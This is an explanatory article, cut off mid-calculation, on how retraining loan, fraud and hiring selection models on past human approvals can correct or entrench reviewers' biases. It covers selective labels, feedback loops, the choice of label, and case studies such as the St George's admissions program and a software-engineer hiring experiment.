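# Retraining selection models on past human approvals: how feedback loops correct or entrench preferences

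## How approvals become training data

A selection model is a statistical model that scores candidates so that an organisation can approve some and turn down others. Banks use such models to decide on loans, online shops to block payments with stolen cards, insurers to flag claims that look fraudulent, and employers to draw up shortlists. Here, "applicant" means whatever is up for approval, whether a person, a payment, an insurance claim, or another model's suggestion. The approval may come from a human reviewer, the model, or both together.

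Organisations usually refit such a model from time to time as new records accumulate. But earlier approvals produced those records. Suppose a bank has turned down nearly all self-employed applicants for ten years. Its repayment histories from that period include almost no self-employed borrowers, and its next model has to use them to estimate how self-employed applicants would repay. A process like this, in which a model's decisions change the data for its next training, is a feedback loop. It can entrench the bank's old preference, meaning that the preference survives retraining or grows stronger. It can also correct the preference, meaning that the bank's decisions move towards what the outcomes support, for instance because the few self-employed people who got loans repaid them well.

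### One retraining round at a lender

A retraining round is one cycle of deciding, recording the results and fitting the model again. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, reduce the deciding and recording to a short list of steps. With the refitting added and small changes in notation, round $t$ at a lender runs like this:

1. Applicants arrive, and the lender records their features $X$: income, debts, past payments and so on.
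2. The current model $f_t$ turns each applicant's features into a score $f_t(X)$, an estimate of the probability that the applicant would repay.
3. The lender takes a decision $D$ on each applicant, with $D=1$ for approval and $D=0$ for rejection. The simplest rule is a threshold $\tau$: approve if $f_t(X) \geq \tau$. If a human reviewer has the last word and departs from the model's recommendation, that decision is an override.
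4. The approved applicants get their loans, and months or years later the lender observes the outcome $Y$, which is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who defaulted. The wait is the label delay. For the rejected, no $Y$ ever arrives.
5. The lender adds the new pairs $(X, Y)$ to its training data and fits the next model, $f_{t+1}$, for use in round $t+1$.

If $S_t$ stands for the training data at the start of the round, the lender's update is

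$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cup \{(X_i, Y_i) : D_i = 1\}$$

and the condition $D_i = 1$ closes the loop, because $D_i$ depended on $f_t$, which the lender had fitted on $S_t$. In the very first round there is no model. Loan officers decide, and their approvals determine whose outcomes the first training set holds. So a preference of the loan officers can find its way into the model even though nobody asked for a model that imitates loan officers. (A lender could ask for exactly that, by making the approval $D$ rather than the outcome $Y$ the label, which is the value the model learns to predict.)

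The share of applicants without an outcome is large and varies over time. In the United States, the rejection rate for credit of any kind was 16.1% over the twelve months to June 2026, according to the New York Fed's *SCE Credit Access Survey* (2026). The same survey had shown 24.8% in October 2025, a record at the time, according to EMARKETER's *Rejection rates for new credit access tick upward* (2025). A lender with average rejection rates would have lacked outcomes for about a quarter of its applicants on the October figure and about a sixth on the June one. The lender rejected these people for their low scores, so they are not a random sample of all applicants.

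### Which side of the decision shows the outcome

Data have selective labels when the outcome appears only for people who received a certain decision. The standard example, used in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), is bail, where a judge learns whether a defendant comes back to court only after releasing the defendant. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) examines a medical example, in which a doctor learns the test results only of patients the doctor chose to test. It lists hiring, welfare services, tax audits and government inspections among the other fields with the same gap.

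Payments resemble loans in this respect. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) describe the situation at the travel site Booking.com, where they worked. If the site lets a fraudulent payment through, the card issuer may report the fraud days or weeks later. If the site blocks the payment, no report will ever confirm or refute its suspicion. Blocking therefore shows the outcome of neither choice, while approval shows both, as Tax and colleagues point out, because the site also learns what would have followed from blocking the payment.

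In insurance, by contrast, an insurer approves a claim by paying it, and a claim paid without question gets no fraud label. Only an investigation produces one. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) note in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* that insurers with a model commonly investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud and never those with the lowest. At the company in *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (2020), inspectors formally investigated less than 1% of claims a year, and the rest stayed unlabelled. Even after an investigation, the label records only what the investigators could establish. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of the Norwegian insurer Fremtind, uses a separate class for claims where the suspicion of fraud stayed strong but the evidence was too weak to report.

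An organisation can find its mistakes only in the cases whose outcomes it sees. A lender learns which of its loans went bad, but not which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Similarly, a payment site learns about fraud it let through, but its labels don't record which of the customers it blocked were honest. An insurer has the reverse problem, because it discovers its false alarms but not the fraudulent claims it paid.

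Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, distinguish between labels that exist for everyone but remain hidden and labels that are created only by acceptance. A blocked payment was either fraudulent or not, whereas a loan that was never made has no repayment record. Its missing $Y$ can only mean what would have happened if the lender had approved it on some particular terms.

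So far, the problem has been that the lender has no outcomes for people below its threshold. If the decision depends on $X$ alone, the outcomes it does have are a fair guide to other people with the same $X$. This is no longer true when human reviewers use information that is not in the data. Say 100 applicants have identical files, and 80 of them would repay. A loan officer talks to all 100, learns a few things that are not in the file, and approves 50, of whom 47 repay. In the training data, that file now has a repayment rate of 94%, when the true rate is 80%. The lender wanted $P(Y=1 \mid X)$ but estimated $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$. If it later drops the interviews and approves everyone with that file, it will expect 6 defaults per hundred loans and get 20. Balachandar and colleagues include the difference between these two probabilities in their model of medical testing, where the doctor can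 see that a patient is in pain but the pain may not be recorded.

The same gaps affect testing. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the decision system one wants to improve. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on credit models in which tests on approved applicants systematically misstated accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole. Valdrighi and colleagues show in their fairness paper that, with data on approved applicants alone, one fairness measure always shows zero disparity between two groups. It compares the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender approves in each group, and among approved applicants that share is 100% in both.

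Lenders can estimate the missing outcomes, a method called reject inference. They can also observe some of them through random approval, in which they approve, with a known probability, some applicants whom the model would reject.

### Five feedback loops

A decision can change more than the training data. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) describe the path from population to decision as a chain of blocks, and classify feedback loops by which block the decision affects. Their five types cover the cases in 24 papers they reviewed.

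| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | Who applies | People from a group with many rejections stop applying |
| Individual | The applicant's real qualities | Getting a loan, or failing to get one, alters a person's actual ability to repay |
| Feature | The recorded features $X$ | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it |
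| Outcome | The outcome $Y$, before anyone observes it | The lender charges a risky applicant a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely |
| Model | The data for training or testing the model | Only people who received loans add repayment records |

The individual and feature loops are easy to confuse. Someone who opens several credit lines to improve a credit score has changed $X$ but is no better able to repay, so this is a feature loop. Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial if it involves this kind of strategic reaction. A higher interest rate that causes defaults creates an outcome loop only if the lender then uses those defaults, for instance as training data. All five loops can operate at one lender at the same time, and which ones do depends on what its decisions cause.

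Retraining acts most directly through the model loop, the main subject here. The other four loops matter when they change who applies, and there are signs that this happens in lending. EMARKETER's report on the New York Fed data put the share of "discouraged borrowers", people who want credit but don't apply because they expect a rejection, at 8% in October 2025, up from 6.6% a year earlier. The figure doesn't show that lenders' models caused the rise, but it means that some of the people missing from a lender's data are also missing from its list of rejections. Applicants also change for reasons unrelated to any model. Their mix can shift (population change), and so can the relation between their features and their outcomes (concept drift).

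Pagan and colleagues say there is no model loop if a record enters the training data regardless of the decision, however often the organisation retrains. For example, a payment site might compute a fraud score for each payment, log it and let every payment through. Notices of fraud can then arrive for any payment, and the site can retrain on all of them without creating a model loop. The loop begins when the site starts blocking payments with high scores.

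Most tests of this loop involve a different kind of selection: recommender systems, which choose songs, videos or products to show users. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) reviewed studies that tested methods against bias over several retraining rounds, in simulation or with live users. Of the 24 studies they found, 22 dealt with recommender systems, and only one covered loan applications, alongside healthcare and policing. Results from recommender systems may not hold for lending, because a recommender that shows the wrong song can try another a minute later, while a lender may wait years for a single outcome.

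### Correcting or entrenching a preference

A small example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* shows how badly the model loop can go wrong even when the population never changes. Each applicant has one feature, $x$, which is $-1$ for nine applicants in ten and $1$ for the rest. All the applicants would repay. The model has a single parameter, $\theta$, which ranges from 0 to an upper limit $B$. Its score is $\theta x$, its estimated probability of repayment is $1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$, and the lender approves anyone with a score of at least 0.

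If the lender had outcomes for everybody, the best fit would be $\theta = 0$, and it would approve everybody. But suppose it starts with $\theta$ slightly above 0. Then only applicants with $x = 1$ get loans. They all repay, and the best fit to their outcomes alone is the largest $\theta$ allowed, so the next round has $\theta = B$. If $B$ is 5, the model puts the chance of repayment for the other nine tenths at under 1%. The lender rejects them all, so later rounds of retraining on approved applicants never include the outcomes that would show the error. Valdrighi and colleagues built this as a worst case, to prove that the error can be as wide as the model's range allows. A realistic model could also represent the fact that both kinds of applicant repay, which this one is too crude to do.

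Pagan and colleagues got a better result from a simulated recommender with two groups of users, one more interested in a certain item than the other. The model started with no information and recorded a user's response only after recommending the item. Its prediction errors for the more interested group soon fell to nearly zero. Errors for the other group stayed large for a long time but eventually fell too, because noise in the features occasionally pushed a few of its members over the threshold for a recommendation, which added their responses to the data.

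Their simulations of the other loops also had mixed results. With a feature loop, a systematic underestimate of one group's interest faded as accurate new observations came in. With a sampling loop, in which users left if they got no recommendation and newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed, one group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. These are toy populations with rules that the researchers chose, so they don't show how often either outcome occurs at a real bank. But they do show that a feedback loop doesn't always make a bias worse, and that more data doesn't always remove it. What determines whether retraining corrects or entrenches a preference in earlier approvals?

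## Choosing what the model should predict

Much depends on the label, which an organisation has to pick before it fits anything. An employer with ten years of application files could train a model to predict any of these:

1. The approval itself, $P(D=1 \mid X)$. Every applicant has a label, because the employer either hired the person or didn't.
2. The outcome among the approved, $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$. The training data contain only the people who got the job, and the label is whether they did it well.
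3. The outcome with every rejected applicant counted as a failure, $P(YD=1 \mid X)$. The data again cover everyone, and the product $YD$ is 1 only for someone who got the job and did it well.

All three labels are in use. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) cites several papers on hiring software that predicts the human decision, and notes that some medical applications fill in missing outcomes with zeros. The lender in the previous section used the outcome among approved applicants. If the people who made the old decisions were prejudiced against a group, the choice of label can determine whether a model trained on the same files is hard or easy on that group.

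### Two groups that look the same on paper

Suppose that applicants from groups A and B have identical files except for the group entry. Individual applicants' real prospects differ in ways that an interviewer can see but nobody writes down. In each group, a quarter of the applicants have a 0.2 chance of doing well in the job, a quarter 0.4, a quarter 0.6 and a quarter 0.8, so the average is 0.50 in both. The reviewers approve applicants from group A if their chance is at least 0.4, but require at least 0.6 for group B.

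So they approve three quarters of A and half of B. The approved members of A succeed at an average rate of 0.60, the mean of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average for B is 0.70 because the reviewers rejected the applicants with a 0.4 chance. The rate for the third label is the product of these two rates, which is $0.75 \times 0.60 = 0.45$ for A and $0.50 \times 0.70 = 0.35$ for B.

| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B |
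| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Outcome among the approved | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Outcome, with the rejected counted as failures | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |

None of the labels shows how A and B truly compare. A model trained to predict approvals ranks B below A, as the reviewers did, and so does a model that counts rejections as failures. A model trained on outcomes among the approved ranks B above A because the reviewers were harder on B.

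The zeros that fill the gap in the third label understate A's true rate by 0.05 and B's by 0.15, so they are less cautious than they may look. B's rate falls further because 30% of its rejected members would have done well, compared with 20% of A's, and B has twice as many rejected members.

### Why prejudice can raise a group's score

Rambachan and Roth prove that this pattern is general, given three ingredients. The first is selective labels. The second is that reviewers see something relevant, $U$, that the data lack. The third is what economists call taste-based discrimination, where a reviewer acts as if approving someone from a particular group carried an extra cost. Let $R=1$ for members of that group and $R=0$ for everybody else. The reviewer approves an applicant if

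$$E[Y \mid X, U, R] \geq c + bR$$

where $c$ is the ordinary bar and $b$ is the extra height for the disfavoured group. In the example, $c$ is 0.4 and $b$ is 0.2.

The paper's main setting is police searches, where the prejudiced decision is to search more Black pedestrians, and it then extends the argument to hiring and lending, where prejudice means fewer approvals. In the hiring version, with $b$ for the strength of the prejudice, the theorems say the following about members of the disfavoured group with any given features $x$. As $b$ grows,

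- their predicted outcome, from a model trained on the approved, rises or stays the same;
- their predicted approval falls or stays the same;
- their predicted outcome, with the rejected counted as failures, falls or stays the same.

The predictions for the other group don't move. Rambachan and Roth call the first result bias reversal and the other two bias inheritance.

The proof is short. Let $\mu$ be the true success rate among group members with features $x$, and let $U^*$ be the amount by which a reviewer's extra information moves the estimate for one particular person up or down from $\mu$. The reviewer approves that person if $\mu + U^* \geq c + b$. The average outcome among the approved is therefore

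$$E[Y \mid X=x, R=1, D=1] = \mu + E[U^* \mid U^* \geq c + b - \mu]$$

A larger $b$ raises the cut-off on the right. Raising a cut-off can't lower the average of the values above it, so the predicted outcome can't fall. But some people lose their approval when $b$ rises. The approval rate loses all of them, and the third label loses any successes they would have had, with nothing to replace them. Prejudice therefore affects these two labels directly, whereas it affects the first only by changing who is in the sample.

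If reviewers had no extra information, $U^*$ would be zero for everyone and the formula would give $\mu$, the right answer for both groups. So the reversal comes from prejudice combined with extra information. Rambachan and Roth show that the results still hold when reviewers make random errors in their estimates, as long as the errors are unrelated to the applicant's hidden qualities and their distribution meets a technical condition. If reviewers deliberately favour a group, $b$ is negative, and a model trained on outcomes gives that group lower scores than it would have received under neutral reviewers.

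These results assume that the model may use group membership, which the law sometimes forbids. They still hold if the rest of the file reveals group membership, but if it does so only in part, the effect of prejudice can go in either direction. Rambachan and Roth describe a feature that nearly all white people in a population have and few Black people do. If most of the Black people at the margin of a decision have that feature, a change in prejudice mainly alters the scores of people with the feature, most of whom are white.

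### The New York simulation

To try this on real features, Rambachan and Roth used records from Stop, Question and Frisk, a programme in which New York City police stopped people on the street and sometimes searched them. The records cover more than 4 million stops and more than 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. The researchers kept only stops of Black and non-Hispanic white pedestrians that had led to a search, so they knew in every case whether the officer had found contraband.

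On one part of these searches, they fitted a model to predict whether a search would find contraband. Its inputs included the person's age, gender, build and race, the time and place, and the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object". They then used the model to simulate an officer's decisions on the other part. A case counted as searched if its predicted chance of contraband was above a cut-off, with separate cut-offs for Black and white pedestrians. Then they removed the stated reasons, which stood in for $U$, and trained new models on the three labels. They repeated this with different gaps between the cut-offs, always counting half of the cases as searched. Black pedestrians made up between 80% and 95% of those searched, depending on the gap.

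As the artificial officer became more prejudiced, the model trained on contraband among the searched placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half of the population, while the models trained on the other two labels placed more of them there. This matches the theorems and shows that the effect can occur with ordinary logistic regression, without ideal predictors or infinite data. But the researchers added the type of prejudice their theory assumes to whatever prejudice real officers had already brought to the searches, so the simulation can't show which way a model trained on the original police records would lean.

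### A favourable score can still be a bad one

Reversal doesn't make the model accurate. In the worked example, B's predicted outcome of 0.70 is further from the truth than A's 0.60, and the error grows with the reviewers' prejudice. In *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, Jin (2022) asks what this error costs a firm that inherits a prejudiced recruiter's records and uses them to hire from the disadvantaged group. The firm trains a model on either approvals or outcomes and treats its score as the chance that an applicant is qualified.

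If the old recruiter was extremely prejudiced, the records include only those group members who did very well in the interview. Nearly all of them turned out to be qualified, so the outcome model gives new applicants scores close to 1 and the firm hires far too many. Jin proves that the outcome label is more profitable up to a certain level of prejudice, and the approval label is more profitable beyond it. The proof assumes that hiring at random would lose money and that, at high levels of prejudice, the applicants on whom the two models disagree aren't too likely to be qualified.

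This result supports copying a bigoted recruiter less strongly than it seems to. In the extreme case, the approval model does better because it hires nobody from the group and earns nothing, while the outcome model hires everyone and loses money. Jin also finds that the outcome label does best with records from a recruiter who favored the group enough to hire every applicant from it, because those records include everyone's outcome.

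### One more round, with the model in charge

So far the reviewers have made all the decisions in the data. Now the model from the worked example decides alone for one round, with the ordinary bar of 0.4 for both groups. Its only input is the file, so the hidden quality that the reviewers could see no longer affects who gets in.

With the outcome label, A's score of 0.60 and B's score of 0.70 both pass the threshold, so the employer approves everyone. The new recruits succeed at a rate of 0.50 in each group. If the employer retrains on this round alone, both scores become 0.50 and the reversal disappears. If it also keeps the old records, and the number of applicants is the same in each round, the scores become 0.54 and 0.57, and they move closer to 0.50 with each round after that.

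Approval no longer depends on $U^*$, so the average of $U^*$ among the approved is the same as in the whole group, which is zero, and only $\mu$ remains in the formula. According to *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the approved cases are enough to recover $\mu$ even if the automated system used a sensitive attribute such as race.

This accuracy comes with worse results for the employer. Although the reviewers were prejudiced, they had screened out the applicants with a 0.2 chance of success, and 64% of the people they approved did well. The model can't tell these applicants from the others, so 50% of the people it approves do well.

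The other labels have the opposite effect and widen the gap. When rejected applicants count as failures, only A clears the bar, with 0.45 to B's 0.35, so the employer approves all of A and none of B. In the next round's data, A's success rate is 0.50 and B's is 0, so the gap has grown from 0.10 to 0.50. For the approval label, suppose the groups are the same size and the employer has places for half of the applicants. The model ranks A first, so A gets all the places. If the employer trains the next model on these decisions, that model will predict approval with certainty for A and rejection with certainty for B. The change is this large only because the files contain nothing except the group. With more information in the files, some members of B would still get in.

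The outcome label corrects B's score only because the employer approves people from B and sees how they perform. When a group's score is below the bar, the employer sees no outcomes that could correct it. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) formalises this problem as censoring. If the bar in the example were 0.65, the employer would approve only B, and A's score would stay at 0.60 regardless of how well its members would perform. The one-parameter lender in the previous section got stuck for the same reason.

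### The case for "bias in, bias out"

Rambachan and Roth call it folk wisdom that a model trained on biased decisions will be biased too. Their first theorem shows that this isn't always true. It is more plausible as a prediction about real organisations, partly because organisations often train on approvals or something close to them.

St George's Hospital Medical School in London automated its assessors' choices before machine learning was common. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors who read applications, wanted a program that would save work and treat every applicant consistently. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school rejected about three quarters of its 2,500 applicants a year on their written applications, and about 70% of those it interviewed got an offer, so the first reading mattered a great deal. Franglen studied how the assessors made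 their choices and wrote rules to reproduce them. In 1979 both the program and the assessors graded the applicants, and they agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial screening.

The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surnames and places of birth. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality. The Commission found that an applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and that women lost three points on average. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or origin. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988. According to Hansard's *st georges medical school* (1988), the school accepted that the allegations were proven and revised its admissions procedures. It also offered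 places to three people it had turned down.

*A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 BMJ editorial (reproduced in the AI Incident Database), stresses that the program copied the school's existing bias and added none of its own. Franglen wrote the rules by hand, but they were meant to reproduce the assessors' decisions, and the program was tested against them too. The 90 to 95% agreement that convinced the school's administrators therefore measured only how well the program imitated the assessors, and a program that perfectly copied an unfair panel would have scored 100%.

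The bias wasn't obvious from the school's intake either. The editorial notes that 12% of the school's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London school. But such figures mean little without the share among applicants, which nobody could find out at the time. Some staff had noticed the rules about names and birthplaces in an internal review, and Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would have only marginal effects. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls being ostracised by colleagues for reporting the program and told that a professorship was now out of the question.

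The same can happen with hiring records. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that if an employer has hired few women for technical jobs, a model trained on its records will learn to treat the traits of the men who were hired as signs of success.

An employer that trains on outcomes avoids this, but only if the outcomes are fair, as Rambachan and Roth assume. In many workplaces, the "outcome" is a rating from a manager, possibly the same one who set a higher bar for B. Suppose the managers in the worked example fail to recognise some of B's successes. If they miss more than one in seven, B's recorded rate falls from 0.70 to below A's 0.60, and the reversal disappears. If they miss three in ten, B's score is 0.49, which still clears the bar of 0.4, so the model approves everybody in the next round as before and the managers' bias stays hidden. But B is no longer strictly selected, so its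 true success rate falls to 0.50. The managers record 0.35, and a model retrained on that round rejects the whole group. The bias is then entrenched, because there are no new outcomes for B.

Biased outcome data is also common outside workplaces. Arrest records depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Hospital records of diagnoses and spending can understate illness among people who get less care. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) collects such examples and concludes that models trained on these labels encode the bias.

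*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that giving a model more information doesn't always improve its predictions. Imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the one who lives there has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences to collect the same arrests there. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again. A model that includes the neighbourhood will therefore predict arrests better but crimes worse. The paper proves that, for models linear in the added feature, leaving the feature out improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people alike in everything else, the feature rises with the recorded label and falls with the true outcome, or the other way round. Checking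 this condition requires some idea of the true outcome, which nobody has recorded.

A test on the biased label won't expose the problem. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) compared five strategies for choosing which extra data to collect for a model that predicts income. One of them, uncertainty sampling, had the smallest accuracy gap between women and men when measured on the observed labels, but was the least fair of the five when measured on the gold-standard labels.

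Even with perfectly fair outcomes, not every form of prejudice produces a reversal. Rambachan and Roth list two other forms that may lead to different conclusions, stereotypes and judgments that are noisier for one group than for the other. To see the effect of noisier judgments in the worked example, suppose the reviewers can't judge applicants from group B at all and approve a random half of them. The approved members of B then succeed at a rate of 0.50, against 0.60 for A. The outcome model ranks B lower, although the groups are equally good, because the reviewers picked well from A and at random from B. Like the reversal, this error would fade once the model decided alone, provided that B's score was high enough for some of its members to be approved.

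The folk wisdom that retraining entrenches old preferences holds when the model predicts approvals or when rejected applicants are counted as failures. It also holds for outcomes if the people who record them share the reviewers' bias. An organisation that wants to correct an old preference should normally train on outcomes among the approved, and focus on finding an outcome that the old reviewers didn't judge. Loan repayment is better in this respect than a manager's rating.

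### When approvals are a reasonable label

The approval decision is still sometimes the better label, or the only one. It is available for every applicant, including those who were rejected, and as soon as it is made. An employer that wants to predict whether people will be good managers in ten years can't wait for the outcome before it builds a model. Some of what reviewers look for may never be recorded. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that in university admissions even "academic success" has several possible definitions, so a model of any one of them may miss what the admissions staff have in mind.

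The best evidence that approvals can contain information missing from outcomes comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and the county has given them a model that predicts whether the child will be placed in foster care. But a child can be at risk without needing to leave home. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) took 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its model, and trained one model on the call workers' decisions and another on foster placement within two years. They then looked at the investigated calls that each model scored highest.

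The model of human decisions was much better at identifying families that the county later offered services to and cases in which a social worker judged the allegations well founded, but much worse at predicting foster placement. This suggests that the call workers had been responding to risks that the placement label leaves out. The evidence is limited because the two extra outcomes are themselves decisions by welfare staff, who may share the call workers' views, and because nobody knows what happened in the calls that were never investigated. A model trained on a mixed label, which uses the human decision where experts seem to agree and the outcome elsewhere, did well on all three measures.

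The same researchers also show how badly approvals can fail as a label. They simulated emergency department triage by staff who recognised most patients in need of priority but often missed younger ones without pain. A model trained on the staff's decisions scored between 0.43 and 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by true need. A model trained on hospital admission, an incomplete measure of that need, scored 0.80. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that agreement among experts doesn't prove their decisions are right, because shared prejudice can produce the same records as shared knowledge.

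Approvals are therefore a sensible label when outcome data are missing, arrive too late or measure something much narrower than the aim, and when there is some reason besides the approvals to trust the reviewers. Random inconsistency among reviewers is a smaller worry than a shared bias. Rambachan and Roth cite work by Bo Cowgill in which a model improves on human decisions that are noisy enough. The approvals also have to come from people. At St George's, the assessors stopped doing the first screening in 1982, so any later "approvals" at that stage were the program's own output, and retraining on them would have added no information about applicants.

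## Checking whether past decisions leave room for correction

Outcome labels can correct an old preference only if reviewers sometimes acted against it. Suppose an employer's reviewers rejected every applicant from group B. The records then contain no outcomes for B, so the next model has to score B's applicants from other data, usually the outcomes of other applicants with similar files. This violates the condition statisticians call positivity, which requires that applicants with any given features $x$ had some chance of approval: $P(D=1 \mid X=x) > 0$. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) discusses this condition.

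The usual corrections for unrepresentative data depend on positivity, which here means that every type of applicant had some chance of approval. Inverse probability weighting, for example, counts each approved applicant $1/P(D=1 \mid X)$ times, so someone who had a one in ten chance of approval counts as ten people. If a type of applicant had no chance of approval, the data include no approved applicants of that type to weight. How much retraining can correct therefore depends on how often the reviewers made exceptions, and for whom.

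### A biased recruiter with good and bad days

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, models a recruiter who can interview only one of two applicants. The stronger applicant would pass the interview with probability $p_1$ and the weaker one with probability $p_0$. The recruiter knows both probabilities and earns a bonus $r$ if the chosen applicant passes, but also gets a private satisfaction $b$ from choosing the weaker applicant's type. Finally, there is a random shock $\eta$, which averages zero and makes the stronger applicant seem more or less appealing on the day. It might come from the weather or a football result, or from which of several recruiters happens to pick up the file. The recruiter chooses the stronger applicant if

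$$r p_1 + \eta > r p_0 + b$$

Let $q$ be the probability that the recruiter gets it right. Cowgill assumes that $q$ is at most one half.

An engineer then trains a model on many such decisions. The label is 1 for applicants who got a job offer and 0 for everybody else, including those who never had an interview, so the rejected count as failures. With enough data, the stronger type's score approaches $q p_1$ and the favoured type's approaches $(1-q) p_0$. The model always picks the type with the higher score, so it picks the stronger applicant if

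$$q > \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1}$$

With $p_1 = 0.6$ and $p_0 = 0.4$, the threshold is 40%.

| How often the recruiter picks the stronger applicant | Score of the stronger type | Score of the favoured type | Pass rate with the recruiter | Pass rate with the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.40 | 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.32 | 44% | 40% |
| 45% | 0.27 | 0.22 | 49% | 60% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 50% | 60% |

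If the recruiter always follows their preference, the model copies their decisions exactly. If they depart from it 20% of the time, the model does worse than the recruiter, because it chooses the favoured type every time and loses the recruiter's occasional good choices. At 45%, the departures act as an unplanned experiment, and the model picks the stronger applicant every time. It still understates that applicant's lead, since the ratio of the two scores is 1.23 and the true ratio is 1.5. The ratios match only at 50%, when the recruiter is in effect choosing at random. Cowgill considers that extremely unlikely in practice, and so expects models to reduce bias more often than they remove it.

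The threshold falls as the gap between the applicants grows. If they pass at rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the recruiter needs to pick the stronger one only 20% of the time, but at 0.52 and 0.48 the threshold is 48%. So a prejudice that harms the employer a lot is easier to correct than one that harms it little.

The threshold also depends on the label. If the engineer trained on the outcomes of approved applicants instead, the scores would approach $p_1$ and $p_0$, because the shocks are unrelated to ability. The model would then rank the applicants correctly for any $q$ above zero, given enough data. In practice, whether there is enough data depends on how many exceptions the records contain.

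Both results depend on the exceptions being accidental. If the recruiter made them for applicants who impressed in some way that the file doesn't show, the model will overrate others with similar files, as in Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal. Accidental exceptions also stop once the model takes over, because it makes the same choice every time. Cowgill points out that adopting an algorithm may remove the variation that made it useful, so later rounds may not supply the exceptions that the first one lacked.

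As at St George's, a good fit to past decisions is not reassuring. In Cowgill's theoretical model, a selection model fits best when the recruiter was biased and perfectly consistent, and in that case it cannot improve on the recruiter's decisions. An engineer who avoids projects with a poor fit will therefore avoid the ones where a selection model could reduce bias most.

### The experiment on software engineers

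Cowgill tested the theory at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained a model on four years of applications, several hundred thousand in all, to predict who would get an offer. As in the theory, applicants who never had an interview counted as failures.

The model then scored about 40,000 new applicants over roughly a year, without the recruiting staff knowing. It estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. The researchers randomly chose half of these 800 to get an interview automatically, whatever a human screener would have decided. The other half went through the normal screening. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

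In the half with normal screening, about 50% got an interview anyway. The automatic interviews added another 30 percentage points, and most of the remaining applicants had withdrawn. To find out how the added applicants performed, Cowgill divided the rise in offers by the rise in interviews:

$$\frac{E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]}{E[T \mid Z=1] - E[T \mid Z=0]}$$

Here $Z$ is the coin toss, $T$ is 1 for an applicant who had an interview, and $Y$ is 1 for an applicant who passed it. Applicants whom the screeners would have approved anyway are equally common in both halves, so they cancel out. This leaves the pass rate of applicants whom the model approved but the screeners would have rejected.

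These people were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than applicants whom the model and the screeners both selected. They were 18% more likely to accept the offer and 12% less likely to show signs of a competing offer, which suggests that other employers had overlooked them too. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the code they added and deleted per day.

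Cowgill attributes the gains to applicants whom the old screeners had been unlikely to choose but had judged inconsistently. Many had no referral, no earlier job in the field or no degree from an elite college. This is the most important finding for the theory but also the least documented, because the 2020 draft gives no figures for it and its section on the role of noise has only a heading. The main results don't depend on that explanation, but they come from one job at one site. By the draft's figures, about 120 added interviews led to about 40 hires, so the productivity estimate is based on few people.

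The experiment also shows why an auditor can't judge a model from its weights alone. A model may mark applicants down for inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants, if the screeners marked them down more. Cowgill found that a feature's weight and the model's effect on applicants with that feature often had opposite signs.

### Five approvals or fifty

Suppose group B's true success rate is 70%, and the employer approves anyone whose predicted chance of success is at least 50%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all applicants from B have identical files and that the model's score for them is the share of approved B applicants who have succeeded so far. The old reviewers approved five people from B for reasons unrelated to their ability.

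The model will reject B if two or fewer of the five succeed. The probability of this is

$$0.3^5 + 5(0.7)(0.3)^4 + 10(0.7)^2(0.3)^3 \approx 0.163$$

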